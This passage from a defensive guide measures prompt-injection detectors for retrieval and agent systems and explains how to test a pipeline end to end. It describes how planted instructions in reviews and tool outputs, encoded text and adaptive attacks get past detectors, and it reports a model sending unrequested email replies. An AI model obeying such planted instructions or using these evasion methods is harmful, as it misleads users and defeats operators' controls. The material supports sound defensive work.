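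| Prismor-1.5B | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| JasperLS (2023) | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

The detectors' false-alarm rates on tool outputs range from zero to over 90%. Many of the flagged outputs are mundane, such as a password-change confirmation to which PIGuard gave the highest possible score. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, with an agreement of 0.67, so false-alarm rates are more predictable than detection rates. But a low rate on prose did not guarantee a low rate on tool outputs, as the results for ProtectAI v2 show. An operator whose collection mixes articles with exported database records should measure false alarms on each separately.

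For most document collections, the ordinary-text column is the most relevant. Horizon-Labs and the two Prompt Guard 2 models are the best of these detectors to try first, because they raise few false alarms on ordinary text and detect injections usefully well on at least the agent benchmarks. But Prompt Guard 2's default threshold is stricter than the 1% setting, so an operator who leaves it unchanged will probably catch fewer injections than the first table shows.

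### Over-defence

Harmless text is much more likely to cause a false alarm when it contains words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". A headphone manual, for example, might tell the owner to ignore a flashing light during charging. Li and Liu built the NotInject test set to measure this over-defence. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, and narrowed down the list with help from three people with security expertise. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words.

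The first version of Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 99% of the NotInject sentences. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%, and GPT-4o and PIGuard each flagged about 13%. PIGuard did well because of an extra step in its training. After a first round of training, Li and Liu ran each token in the classifier's vocabulary through it on its own. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with these texts added. PIGuard's accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and it also caught slightly more attacks.

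That improvement is probably smaller on other text, because the same model, given the same prompt, wrote both the added training texts and the test sentences. PIGuard's 9.4% false-alarm rate on ordinary text in Liu's tests also suggests this.

Shire and Kim tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600. The best of the three detectors they trained themselves was nearly perfect on ordinary test data, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones they wrote. When they added 419 harmless lookalikes to its training data, the rate on their own prompts fell to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. A detector can therefore pass a test of over-defence just because its developers trained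 it on similar text.

Raising the threshold helped little, because the detector gave high scores to many harmless prompts. In one training run, about a third of them scored 0.9 or more. None of the three detectors had a threshold that kept its high accuracy on ordinary test data while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts.

Ready-made detectors had the same problem. On the full set of 1,472 prompts, ProtectAI v2 flagged 22% and Prompt Guard 2 (86M) flagged 15%. Shire and Kim also altered some of the harmless prompts by wrapping them in JSON, padding them with other text or putting an official-looking line in front. The detectors flagged 45% and 33% of these versions, respectively. The padding was meant to imitate retrieved passages, so the detectors may also flag harmless passages in RAG, although the underlying texts were prompts chosen for being difficult, not typical documents.

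False positive rates also varied with subject matter. One of Shire and Kim's detectors, a simple model based on word frequencies, flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but no harmless medical ones, so a law firm and a hospital could get very different results from the same product.

General safety filters raise fewer false alarms on NotInject, but this is weak evidence in their favour because they screen for harmful content in general, not for injections. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight such filters in *Safety Reconstructed*. Most flagged almost nothing, while the worst, Granite Guardian, flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 classified 99.7% of NotInject correctly but detected only 28% of attacks.

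### Rare attacks in a large collection

If attacks are rarer than the one chunk in a thousand assumed earlier, an even larger share of the alarms is false. In a collection of a million chunks, 100 of which contain injected instructions, a detector with Prompt Guard 2's 69.4% detection rate on AgentDojo and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 69 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and 31 injected chunks would stay in the collection. Checking every alarm by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 84 hours.

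Shire and Kim found the same effect with their best detector. Its alarms were correct 89% of the time when one text in ten was an attack, but only 7% of the time when one in 1,000 was.

Half the alarms in the example would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.007%, or one harmless chunk in 14,400. Published tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million chunks.

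If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and each question retrieves ten of them, 9.6% of questions will lose at least one chunk, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If one manual's wording triggers the detector, that manual's chunks will be removed every time, and customers asking about that product will keep getting poor answers while other customers see no problem.

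### When to screen

An operator can screen chunks at ingestion, when they enter the collection, or at query time, after the system retrieves them. Screening at ingestion checks each chunk once and adds no delay to answers. The shop's 40,000 chunks of 800 tokens split into 80,000 pieces that fit Prompt Guard 2's 512-token window. At the speeds listed on Meta's model card, processing them one at a time would take about 26 minutes with the smaller model and two hours with the larger one. Staff can also review the alarms before any customer is affected. The operator has to screen the whole collection again after changing the detector, and each document again after it is edited.

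Query-time screening is necessary when the system fetches web pages live or uses a judge that takes the question as input. Screening five chunks, split into ten pieces, would add about 0.2 seconds with the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.9 seconds with the larger, or less if the pieces run in parallel. If the reranker is a general language model, the detector should run before it, since an instruction in a chunk can affect the ranking. The detector then has to check all 50 candidates, which takes about 1.9 seconds with the smaller model if it processes them one at a time.

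For a private collection, screening at ingestion is usually the better choice, because the delay doesn't matter and a person can correct the mistakes.

### Splitting text and stripping markup

Many classifiers cut off text that exceeds their context window. With a 512-token window and an 800-token chunk, the last 288 tokens would reach the language model unchecked. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The system then uses the highest segment score.

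Overlapping the segments helps catch instructions that fall across a boundary. But overlap adds segments, and each one can cause a false alarm. If 1% of harmless segments cause one and the errors are independent, about 2% of harmless two-segment chunks will. The operator should therefore set the threshold using whole chunks, split the same way as in the live system.

Markup, the codes that format a page or label the fields of a record, causes many false alarms. Liu found that stripping it from harmless software documentation cut the false alarm rate from 24.6% to 5.6% for PIGuard and from 9.8% to 4.2% for ProtectAI v2. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many injections.

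Removing field names before screening is an easy improvement at the default threshold, but it did not make weak detectors effective. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections without the field names, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. If a system strips markup before screening, it should also give the stripped version to the model. Otherwise the model receives some text that was never screened.

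### Setting the threshold

The default threshold is often a poor choice. At a threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73% of AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of harmless outputs. When the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives, it caught only 2.1% of injections. No threshold makes this detector useful on that kind of text, and an operator can only discover this by measuring both missed injections and false positives on similar data.

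An operator can calibrate the detector's threshold much like a relevance threshold. The operator runs the detector on a few thousand chunks known to be harmless, chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, and sets the threshold at the score that gives that rate. With 5,000 chunks and a target of 1%, 50 chunks should score above the threshold. The operator then adds published test attacks to some chunks and counts how many the detector catches.

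Small samples give unreliable thresholds. Liu's AgentDojo set had 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determined each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The Llama judge's detection rate was 55.3%, but because a few harmless outputs scored high, the 95% confidence interval ran from 27% to 75%. Liu also set the thresholds on the same harmless texts used for the test, which favours the detectors. An operator should check the chosen threshold on a second batch of chunks.

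### Dropping the chunk or stopping the task

When the detector flags a chunk, the system can drop it and continue, or stop and ask a person. Liu counts a task as blocked in either case, because an agent usually needs every tool output to finish its work. A false alarm does less harm in question answering. If the system wrongly drops one of five chunks, the other four may still contain the answer, and the system can replace the dropped chunk with the next-ranked one.

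Stopping also means that an attacker who plants an obvious instruction in a popular review could make the assistant refuse every question that retrieves it, which has the same effect as jamming. Dropping the chunk is therefore the better default for a system that only answers questions. Stopping makes more sense where the model can send messages or spend money, since other retrieved chunks may carry a version of the same attack that the detector missed. In both cases, the system should record where the flagged chunk came from so staff can check everything else from that source.

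## Why detectors miss embedded instructions

Horizon-Labs caught more injections in AgentDojo and τ-bench than any other detector Liu tested, yet it missed 18% of those in AgentDojo and 62% of those in BIPIA. Better training data could prevent some of these misses. Others happen because the passage alone doesn't show whether an instruction is hostile.

### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text copied from the test benchmarks and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none from the test half. At 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections from both halves and 95.1% of those from the test half alone, so memorised attacks explain little of its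 score. But the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard caught 2.1% of injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs, which look different from those documents.

Another comparison separates the effect of an attack's wording from that of its surroundings. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, but only as short prompts. Liu had placed all 62 in τ-bench's product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to interpret the small difference, but a large benefit from familiar wording would probably have been visible.

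By contrast, Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no attack text from the three test benchmarks in the five relevant training sources, yet Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. New attack wording in a familiar format did not lower the detection rate of Horizon-Labs or the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. When Liu switched to five other attack wordings in AgentDojo, some of them variants of the first set, Horizon-Labs's rate rose from 82.2% to 87.9% and Prompt Guard 2's rose from 69.4% to 78.8%.

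Changing the subject of an attack, like changing its format, can cause a detector to miss it. One of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 99% of attacks that used medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those that used software code vocabulary. Their simpler detector, based on word frequencies, caught 91.6% of the same code attacks, so it is possible to detect most of them.

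Developers who test a detector on data like its training data will overestimate how well it works. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) retested DataSentinel, a detector that had missed none of the attacks in its own benchmark. It missed 48.8% of attacks in AgentDojo and 66.7% in a broader benchmark that they built. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which detectors scored several points higher on ordinary test splits than on a dataset left out of training entirely.

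The obvious remedy is to train the detector on the kind of text it will screen. For the shop, that means reviews and policy pages with test attacks inserted, rather than a public collection of hostile prompts. This is probably the most useful improvement an operator can make, but the evidence for it comes from few detectors. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough for anyone to check their training data, and they also differ in other ways. The shop would also have to retrain the detector as it adds new kinds of text, since one trained on reviews may do badly on scanned invoices.

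### Many wordings, and many harmless instructions

An instruction to a model can be a blunt command, a polite request or something close to ordinary advice. Harmless documents are also full of instructions, such as "hold down the button" in a headphone manual or "keep your receipt" on a returns page. A detector that flagged every instruction would remove these documents, while one that flagged only typical attack phrases would miss attacks worded differently.

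Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors on the seven attacks from their shopping experiment and reported F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Prompt Guard 2 scored 95.6% on the fixed instruction and 80.6% on one of the gradient-based attacks, with no false alarms. On the three attacks written by a language model, it scored between 0% and 0.5%. Qwen3Guard, a general safety filter, scored 42.3% on one of those three but close to 0% on the other two. Llama Guard 4, another general filter, did poorly on every attack except one of the gradient-based ones.

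Prompt Guard 2 therefore caught the attacks that retrieval and reranking usually stopped anyway. Those two stages had already stopped most products that carried the fixed instruction, but far fewer of those with model-written attacks. An operator who adds a detector to a reranker may gain less protection than expected, because here both were weak against the same text, which resembled the persuasive writing in ordinary product descriptions.

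Prompt Guard 2 detected these attacks well after further training. Yin and colleagues trained it on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries, then tested it on other queries. It scored between 90.4% and 98.6% on each of the seven attacks. With equal numbers of attacked and clean descriptions, the average was 96.9% according to their detailed results, though they give 97.3% in their introduction. With about nine clean descriptions for each attacked one, the average fell to 81.2%, mainly because false alarms made up a larger share of all alarms.

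This is good evidence that a small detector can learn a known attack from few examples. An operator who finds a planted instruction in the logs could train a detector on it, along with variations, to catch others of the same kind. But training and testing used the same seven attacks and the same product catalogue, so the test doesn't measure how well the retrained detector would catch a new attack, or one of the seven rewritten to evade it.

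*PromptSleuth* instead judges the purpose of the text. A language model first summarises the permitted task and the incoming text as task descriptions of two to five words. It then labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the permitted one, and the system raises an alarm if any is unrelated. For the shop, the permitted task might be "answer returns question" and the planted one "promote rival shop". Rewording the planted instruction should not change its description much.

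With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the method missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless inputs. In AgentDojo, it missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. With the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, it still missed very few attacks in the first benchmark but flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs, because the model listed task-like text in the data as tasks. A manual or a recipe could cause the same error. GPT-5-mini avoided this error but took 13.6 seconds per check, compared with 5.6 seconds to answer a trivial question.

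These results are strong for fixed attacks and cover more variety than most tests. However, much of the benchmark is hostile text that users submit, so it provides weaker evidence about instructions inside long retrieved passages. The method also depends on the hostile task being unrelated to the permitted one. If a customer asks about headphones, an instruction to recommend another brand might count as related. Wang and colleagues trace the few remaining misses to this kind of problem, in which the model describes two similar tasks the same way.

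### Instructions that are hostile only in context

Most detectors receive the passage without the user's request, although the request can determine whether an instruction is acceptable. For example, an assistant should follow the set-up steps on a web page if the user asked it to, but not if the user asked only for a summary. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore sorts text into three classes: text without instructions, text with instructions that fit the intended task, and text with instructions that conflict with it. It found that existing detectors often treat both kinds of instruction as malicious.

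Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well detectors work from the text alone. They created 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed the assistant already had permission to act, the other made a neutral request, and neither used typical attack phrases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the first Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

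This partly tests something the detectors were not meant to do, since Meta defines an attack as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The clause also made little difference to the model that received the emails. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unrequested reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. More importantly, replying to either version was correct when the user had asked for replies and wrong when the user had asked only for a summary. A detector that receives only the email has to give it the same score in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

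Giving a detector the user's request helps only if the detector can use it. When Liu filled in Sheltron's separate field for the user's goal, the classifier ranked AgentDojo's injected outputs above harmless ones more reliably, and its ranking score rose from 0.86 to 0.91. But its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, because some harmless outputs received very high scores. The two language-model judges, which also received the request, did much better than Sheltron in AgentDojo.

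The judges' results also varied with the attacker's goal. BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and Liu measured each group separately, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the two groups of attacks on programming answers, but only 1% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's question. Sheltron, run without the request, caught 87% of the attacks that change how the model answers, but only 16% of one group of programming attacks. Instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%.

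Attacks that change the answer are a central threat to a system that only answers questions, so the judge's 1% is discouraging. This result may be due more to the prompt than to the model, though, because Liu asked only about unrequested actions and told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people. Operators who use a judge should test it separately on each kind of harm that matters for their system.

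A newer detector gives more reason for optimism. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (a different Liu) judge each sentence by how well it fits the request and the rest of the document. For a sentence *s* in a document *d*, they compute

*E*(*q*, *d*) − *E*(*q*, *d* without *s*)

where *E* is an embedding and *q* is the user's request. The difference captures what the sentence adds in that context. A small neural network receives this difference together with the embedding of the sentence alone, and estimates whether the sentence is malicious. The system removes the sentences it flags and passes on the rest, so the genuine part of the headphones review would survive. In tests on agents, the detector added almost nothing to the running time.

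Filtering whole sentences is also the system's main weakness. If someone works an instruction into a sentence that contains useful information, the system has to keep both or lose both. Good results on AgentDojo also call for caution, because Liu and colleagues had a language model generate the training data from examples in three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, so some of the test text resembles the training data.

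Even with the user's request, a detector may not be able to tell whether an embedded instruction is legitimate. Suppose a page in the shop's collection contains an instruction to mention a restocking fee whenever a customer asks about opened headphones. The assistant should probably comply if the shop's staff wrote it, but should ignore it if it appears in a customer's review. A record of who wrote each chunk would distinguish the two cases, but a better text classifier could not, because the wording and the customer's question are the same in both.

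### Text that the detector does not process in the same way

A detector can also miss an instruction because the text it processes differs from the text that reaches the model. The simplest cause is that many classifiers cut off long text unless the operator splits it first. BIPIA's attacks can appear at the end of a document, so some of the attacks missed in Liu's tests may have been in text the detector never processed, though Liu gives no count.

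Formatting can also change the text before it reaches the model. AgentDojo's software rearranges line breaks when it converts records into tool outputs, so Liu could not find the planted attacks by searching for their exact text and had to compare each output with its clean version. A phrase list can fail for the same reason. An operator can avoid this by running the detector on the final text that goes into the prompt. An operator who screens documents only at ingestion should at least apply the same formatting first.

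Encoding is a harder case in principle, because a language model may be able to interpret text with disguised characters while a small classifier cannot, but the published evidence is less worrying. Shire and Kim tested 405 attacks with altered characters, and the three detectors they had trained caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of them. ProtectAI v2 caught 90.6%, compared with 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test data. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 32.4% of the altered attacks and 36.9% of the ordinary ones. Shire and Kim had trained their detectors on the same types of alteration, so those detectors' results show that known disguises are manageable, but not whether new ones would be.

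The detector also applies less computation to a passage than the model does. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that filters have to decide quickly from a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length before it answers. The model may therefore work out an implicit instruction that the filter misses. A larger judge narrows this difference, but it needs nearly as much computation for each chunk as a second full answer.

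### Attackers who adapt to the detector

These weaknesses become more serious when an attacker can try a text, observe the result and revise it. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks with access to the detector's scores succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. They still consider detectors worth having because detectors are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

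An operator can keep the detector's scores secret, and most attackers can learn only from the system's visible behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested this weaker attacker with *AutoDojo*, which revises an attack using only the defended agent's responses. The agent in the next table ran on GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks are longer and more varied than AgentDojo's.

| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: static attack success | AgentDojo: adaptive attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: static attack success | AgentDyn: adaptive attack success |
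|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Context-aware detector | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

PIGuard lets through 0% of static attacks in AgentDojo but more than a quarter of adaptive attacks. Its detection rate in Liu's tests was only 2.1%, but those tests used a much stricter threshold. At its normal setting, PIGuard flags far more text, both hostile and harmless, which helps explain why the agent completed only 44.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. Prompt Guard 2 rarely interferes with the agent's work in AgentDojo, but it also stops very few attacks.

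The context-aware detector gave the best balance of the four. It kept most of its protection under adaptive attacks, even in AgentDyn, whose tasks and tools were new to it. These figures are probably optimistic. The adaptive attack was not especially strong, since it succeeded less often than the static one on the undefended agent. Some of the researchers who built the detector also built *AutoDojo*, and nobody else has yet reported an attempt to break the detector.

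Training on altered attacks improved the detector further. Liu and colleagues added paraphrased attacks to the training data and, separately, tried small changes to the embeddings of attacks. Both methods could reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks in AgentDojo to zero, with a modest loss of completed tasks. The right amount of this training varied a lot. On banking tasks, it sharply reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of completed tasks, while on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, many fewer tasks were completed and security improved only slightly. Operators would have to choose the amount using data from their own system, before knowing which attacks will come.

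Including simple paraphrases in training protected against an attacker that was not used in training. This is reasonable evidence that detectors are not bound to fail under attack. Liu and colleagues got similar results with two other agent models, but all of these results involve a single automated attacker, and a patient human attacker could do better.

### What the proofs about filtering assume

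Two theoretical results set limits on filtering, and both are easy to overstate. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The model has enough computation to open the puzzle and act on the harmful request inside, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

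The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough for a harmful one to pass as one of them. Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the purpose, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. In two further theorems, they drop the speed requirement, but the model in those theorems holds a key that helps malicious users get harmful prompts past the filter.

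The theorem is about users who ask a model for harmful material. It plausibly extends to retrieved passages, since they are also input to the model, though Ball and colleagues do not make that case. The proof rules out a general guarantee that a small, fast filter will protect any model placed behind it, but it does not imply that a real detector will miss a particular share of attacks on a real model. Filters that rewrite the prompt instead of rejecting it face a similar limit, assuming a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting.

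Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a simpler argument that needs no cryptography. They consider two situations in which the system has exactly the same information. In one, an instruction is legitimate, and in the other, an attacker has produced the same text with a false claim that the system cannot check. The system must therefore follow the instruction with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the legitimate instruction with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

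The argument is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem does not establish how often that happens, since it depends on what the system can verify. In the restocking-fee example, a system that stores only text cannot distinguish the staff's instruction from the reviewer's. If it also records which account uploaded each page, the two situations are no longer identical, and the limit does not apply as long as the attacker cannot use a staff account.

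*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a perfect detector would show only that untrusted text is present. The system would still have to determine whether anyone had authorised the operation that the text requests.

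## Testing the whole pipeline and limiting the harm of a miss

Every stage described so far lets some hostile text through, so an operator needs to measure how much gets past all of them together and limit the harm that text can do once it reaches the model.

### Preparing the test

The test starts with a list of everyone who can write to the collection. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, recommends that testers first list every place where outside text enters a system, including retrieved documents. In the shop, staff write the policy pages, manufacturers supply the manuals, and any customer can post a review. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* counts prompts, an easily overlooked route, among the sources of poisoned data. This matters for any system that saves past conversations in its collection.

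For each group, the operator notes which fields its members can edit and whether anyone checks the text first. An attack success rate of 12% is far more worrying if the attack requires only a customer account than if it requires a staff account, and the rate alone doesn't show which kind of account is needed.

Next, the operator collects a few thousand harmless chunks from the live system, exactly as they reach the filters, sampling each kind of source separately. The operator uses some of these chunks to set thresholds and the rest to test the result. Public test data is a poor substitute. Liu cites a 2025 comparison of nine open detectors that used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. In Liu's own tests, however, PIGuard missed nearly all AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate. Liu also had to exclude two other detectors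 because they flagged every harmless chunk of software documentation.

The operator then runs the whole system on this harmless text before adding any attack. OWASP's testing guide explains that without this baseline, nobody can tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. The clean run also records the normal answer to each test question and the normal rank of each document, both of which later steps need.

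The operator takes the first attacks from public benchmarks and plants each one where the attacker it simulates could have written it. For example, an instruction from a customer goes into a review, not a policy page. The set should include false statements and refusal-inducing text as well as instructions, or the score will measure only one of the threats. The operator should plant the attacks in a separate copy of the collection, so that no real customer gets an answer based on them.

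Small tests measure attack success rates imprecisely. If attacks succeed on 12 of 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, so a drop from 12% to 9% after adding a filter would not show that the filter helped.

### Running every stage and recording the losses

After planting the documents, the operator rebuilds the search index and runs everything from the retriever to the final answer. Pasting the planted text straight into the prompt is quicker but gives a different result. In the shopping test by Yin and colleagues, the seven attacks from tenth place succeeded on average 30.0% of the time with retrieval held fixed and 22.7% with a rebuilt index. The fixed instruction's success rate fell by about two thirds, while that of the best model-written attack rose slightly.

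The operator records the stage where each planted document stopped, as Yin and colleagues did, and counts the detector as a separate stage. The next table illustrates the shop's records with invented figures for 100 planted documents of each kind.

| Planted document | Not retrieved | Dropped by reranker | Flagged by detector | Reached the model, no effect | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
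| Kettle review with an instruction | 70 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Headphones review with an instruction | 10 | 15 | 45 | 18 | 12 |
| False returns page | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The overall success rate of 24% does not describe any of the three rows. A manager who had only that number might buy a better detector, although the detector has no part in the largest problem. The 39 documents in the fourth column of figures got past every filter, and only the answering model's behaviour kept them from doing harm, so a change of model could turn many of them into successful attacks.

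It helps to have each stage judge every planted document, including those an earlier stage has removed, and to log the verdicts without acting on them. Testers can then compare the verdicts to see whether two stages stop the same documents or different ones.

The operator should also test the same system on ordinary questions with no attack present, once with the filters on and once with them off, and compare the individual answers as well as the totals. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without filters and 690 with them. The net loss is ten, but the filters may have made 25 correct answers wrong and 15 wrong answers correct. If 20 of the 25 concern one product, customers asking about it are getting much worse service than the totals show.

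### Testers who know the defence

Static attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, so the operator also needs authorised testers who know how the defence works and are allowed to revise their attempts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends this kind of testing and advises testing agents in an isolated environment before they go into production.

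The operator should agree the scope with the testers in writing and give them a fixed budget. The testers' report should state how many attempts and hours each success took, because a success could come on the third try or after a fortnight. If skilled testers fail in two days, the operator still knows little about whether a longer attempt would succeed. OWASP's guide also recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately.

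These exercises can also test the monitoring. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so failed calls to software tools may give them away early. An operator can count how many attempts the testers make before anyone on the staff notices.

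The pipeline should be tested again whenever the model, prompt, retriever or chunking changes. A new reranker scores on a different scale, new chunk boundaries can join an instruction to useful text or cut it in half, and a new answering model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. The test should keep the attacks that succeeded last time and add new ones, because a detector retrained on the old attacks will easily catch them.

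A full run takes time, so a quick check between full runs is useful. The operator can repeat Yin and colleagues' test, which moves a planted document to another place in the list. This shows how much the reranker and the answering model each depend on position, and it requires no access to either model's internals.

### Why the rates for separate stages do not multiply

Suppose the operator plants 100 documents and tests three stages separately on all of them. The retriever lets through 80, the reranker 50 and the detector 30. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%.

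The multiplication is valid only if the documents that pass one stage are no more likely than the others to pass the next. But the stages may fail to stop the same documents. If the 30 documents that the detector misses are all among the 50 that the reranker lets through, and those 50 are all among the 80 that the retriever returns, all 30 reach the model.

| | Left after the retriever | Left after the reranker | Left after the detector |
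|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages | 80 | 40 | 12 |
| Fully overlapping blind spots | 80 | 50 | 30 |

In the second row, the detector stops 70 documents when tested alone. In the pipeline, earlier stages have already removed 50 of those, so it stops only 20 more. It is also possible that every document fails at least one stage, in which case none gets through. From the three separate rates, we can therefore conclude only that the combined rate is between 0% and 30%.

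In real pipelines, the attacks that get through retrieval and reranking probably tend to be the ones the detector misses, because fluent, on-topic text ranks well and gives a detector little to find. The shopping test allows a rough estimate for equal numbers of products carrying the fixed instruction and products carrying model-written attacks, all starting in tenth place. Retrieval and reranking let through 20.5% of the first group and 57.3% of the second, or 39% on average. Prompt Guard 2's scores imply that it missed about 8% of the fixed instructions and nearly all the model-written attacks, or 54% on average. Multiplying the averages predicts that 21% would reach the model. Calculating each group separately gives 29%, almost all of them model-written. This still assumes that, within each group, the detector does as well on the attacks that get through reranking as on the rest.

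Testing the detector alone also cannot show how the stages change one another's input. When the detector drops a chunk and the system replaces it with the next in rank, the replacement may be another planted document that would otherwise have ranked too low to be included.

Repeated attempts matter as much as overlap. If each planted document has a 12% chance of getting through and ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. At 30% each, it is 97%. Ten copies of the same review will mostly pass or fail together, so their combined chance stays close to 12%. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better than 72% chance. Limiting how many documents one account can add is therefore more useful than it first appears.

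### Controlling what enters and what the model can reach

Some hostile text will get through at any of these rates, so the remaining protection has to come from the system around the filters.

Restricting who can add documents protects against false statements as well as instructions. The shop could keep its policy pages and reviews in separate indexes and answer questions about returns from the policy pages alone. A false deadline in a review then could not reach the answer, however well written the review was. The strongest measured evidence for relying on trusted sources comes from Shen and colleagues' tests of ReliabilityRAG, which almost never accepted a planted passage from the bottom of the ranking. However, checking 200 new reviews a day at 30 seconds each would take staff an hour and 40 minutes. An assistant that answers from policy pages alone would also miss useful information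 in reviews, such as a customer's report that the returns desk closes early on Fridays.

Source records take less work to add. The system stores with each chunk who uploaded it, when, and from which original document. Software can then apply different rules to staff pages and reviews, which a text classifier cannot do reliably. After an attack, staff can use the records to find and delete everything else from the same account. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that an injection stored in a document collection affects every later session that retrieves it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, which gives the user a chance to notice that a "policy" is really somebody's review. These measures don't help if an attacker takes over a staff account, or if a member of staff copies a customer's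 text into a policy page.

Access rights limit what an instruction can make the model read or do after the model accepts it. To restrict reading, OWASP recommends document stores that check permissions and keep data for different groups of users strictly apart. The check has to come before retrieval, because a model can't leak a salary file that it never received. To restrict actions, David C advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

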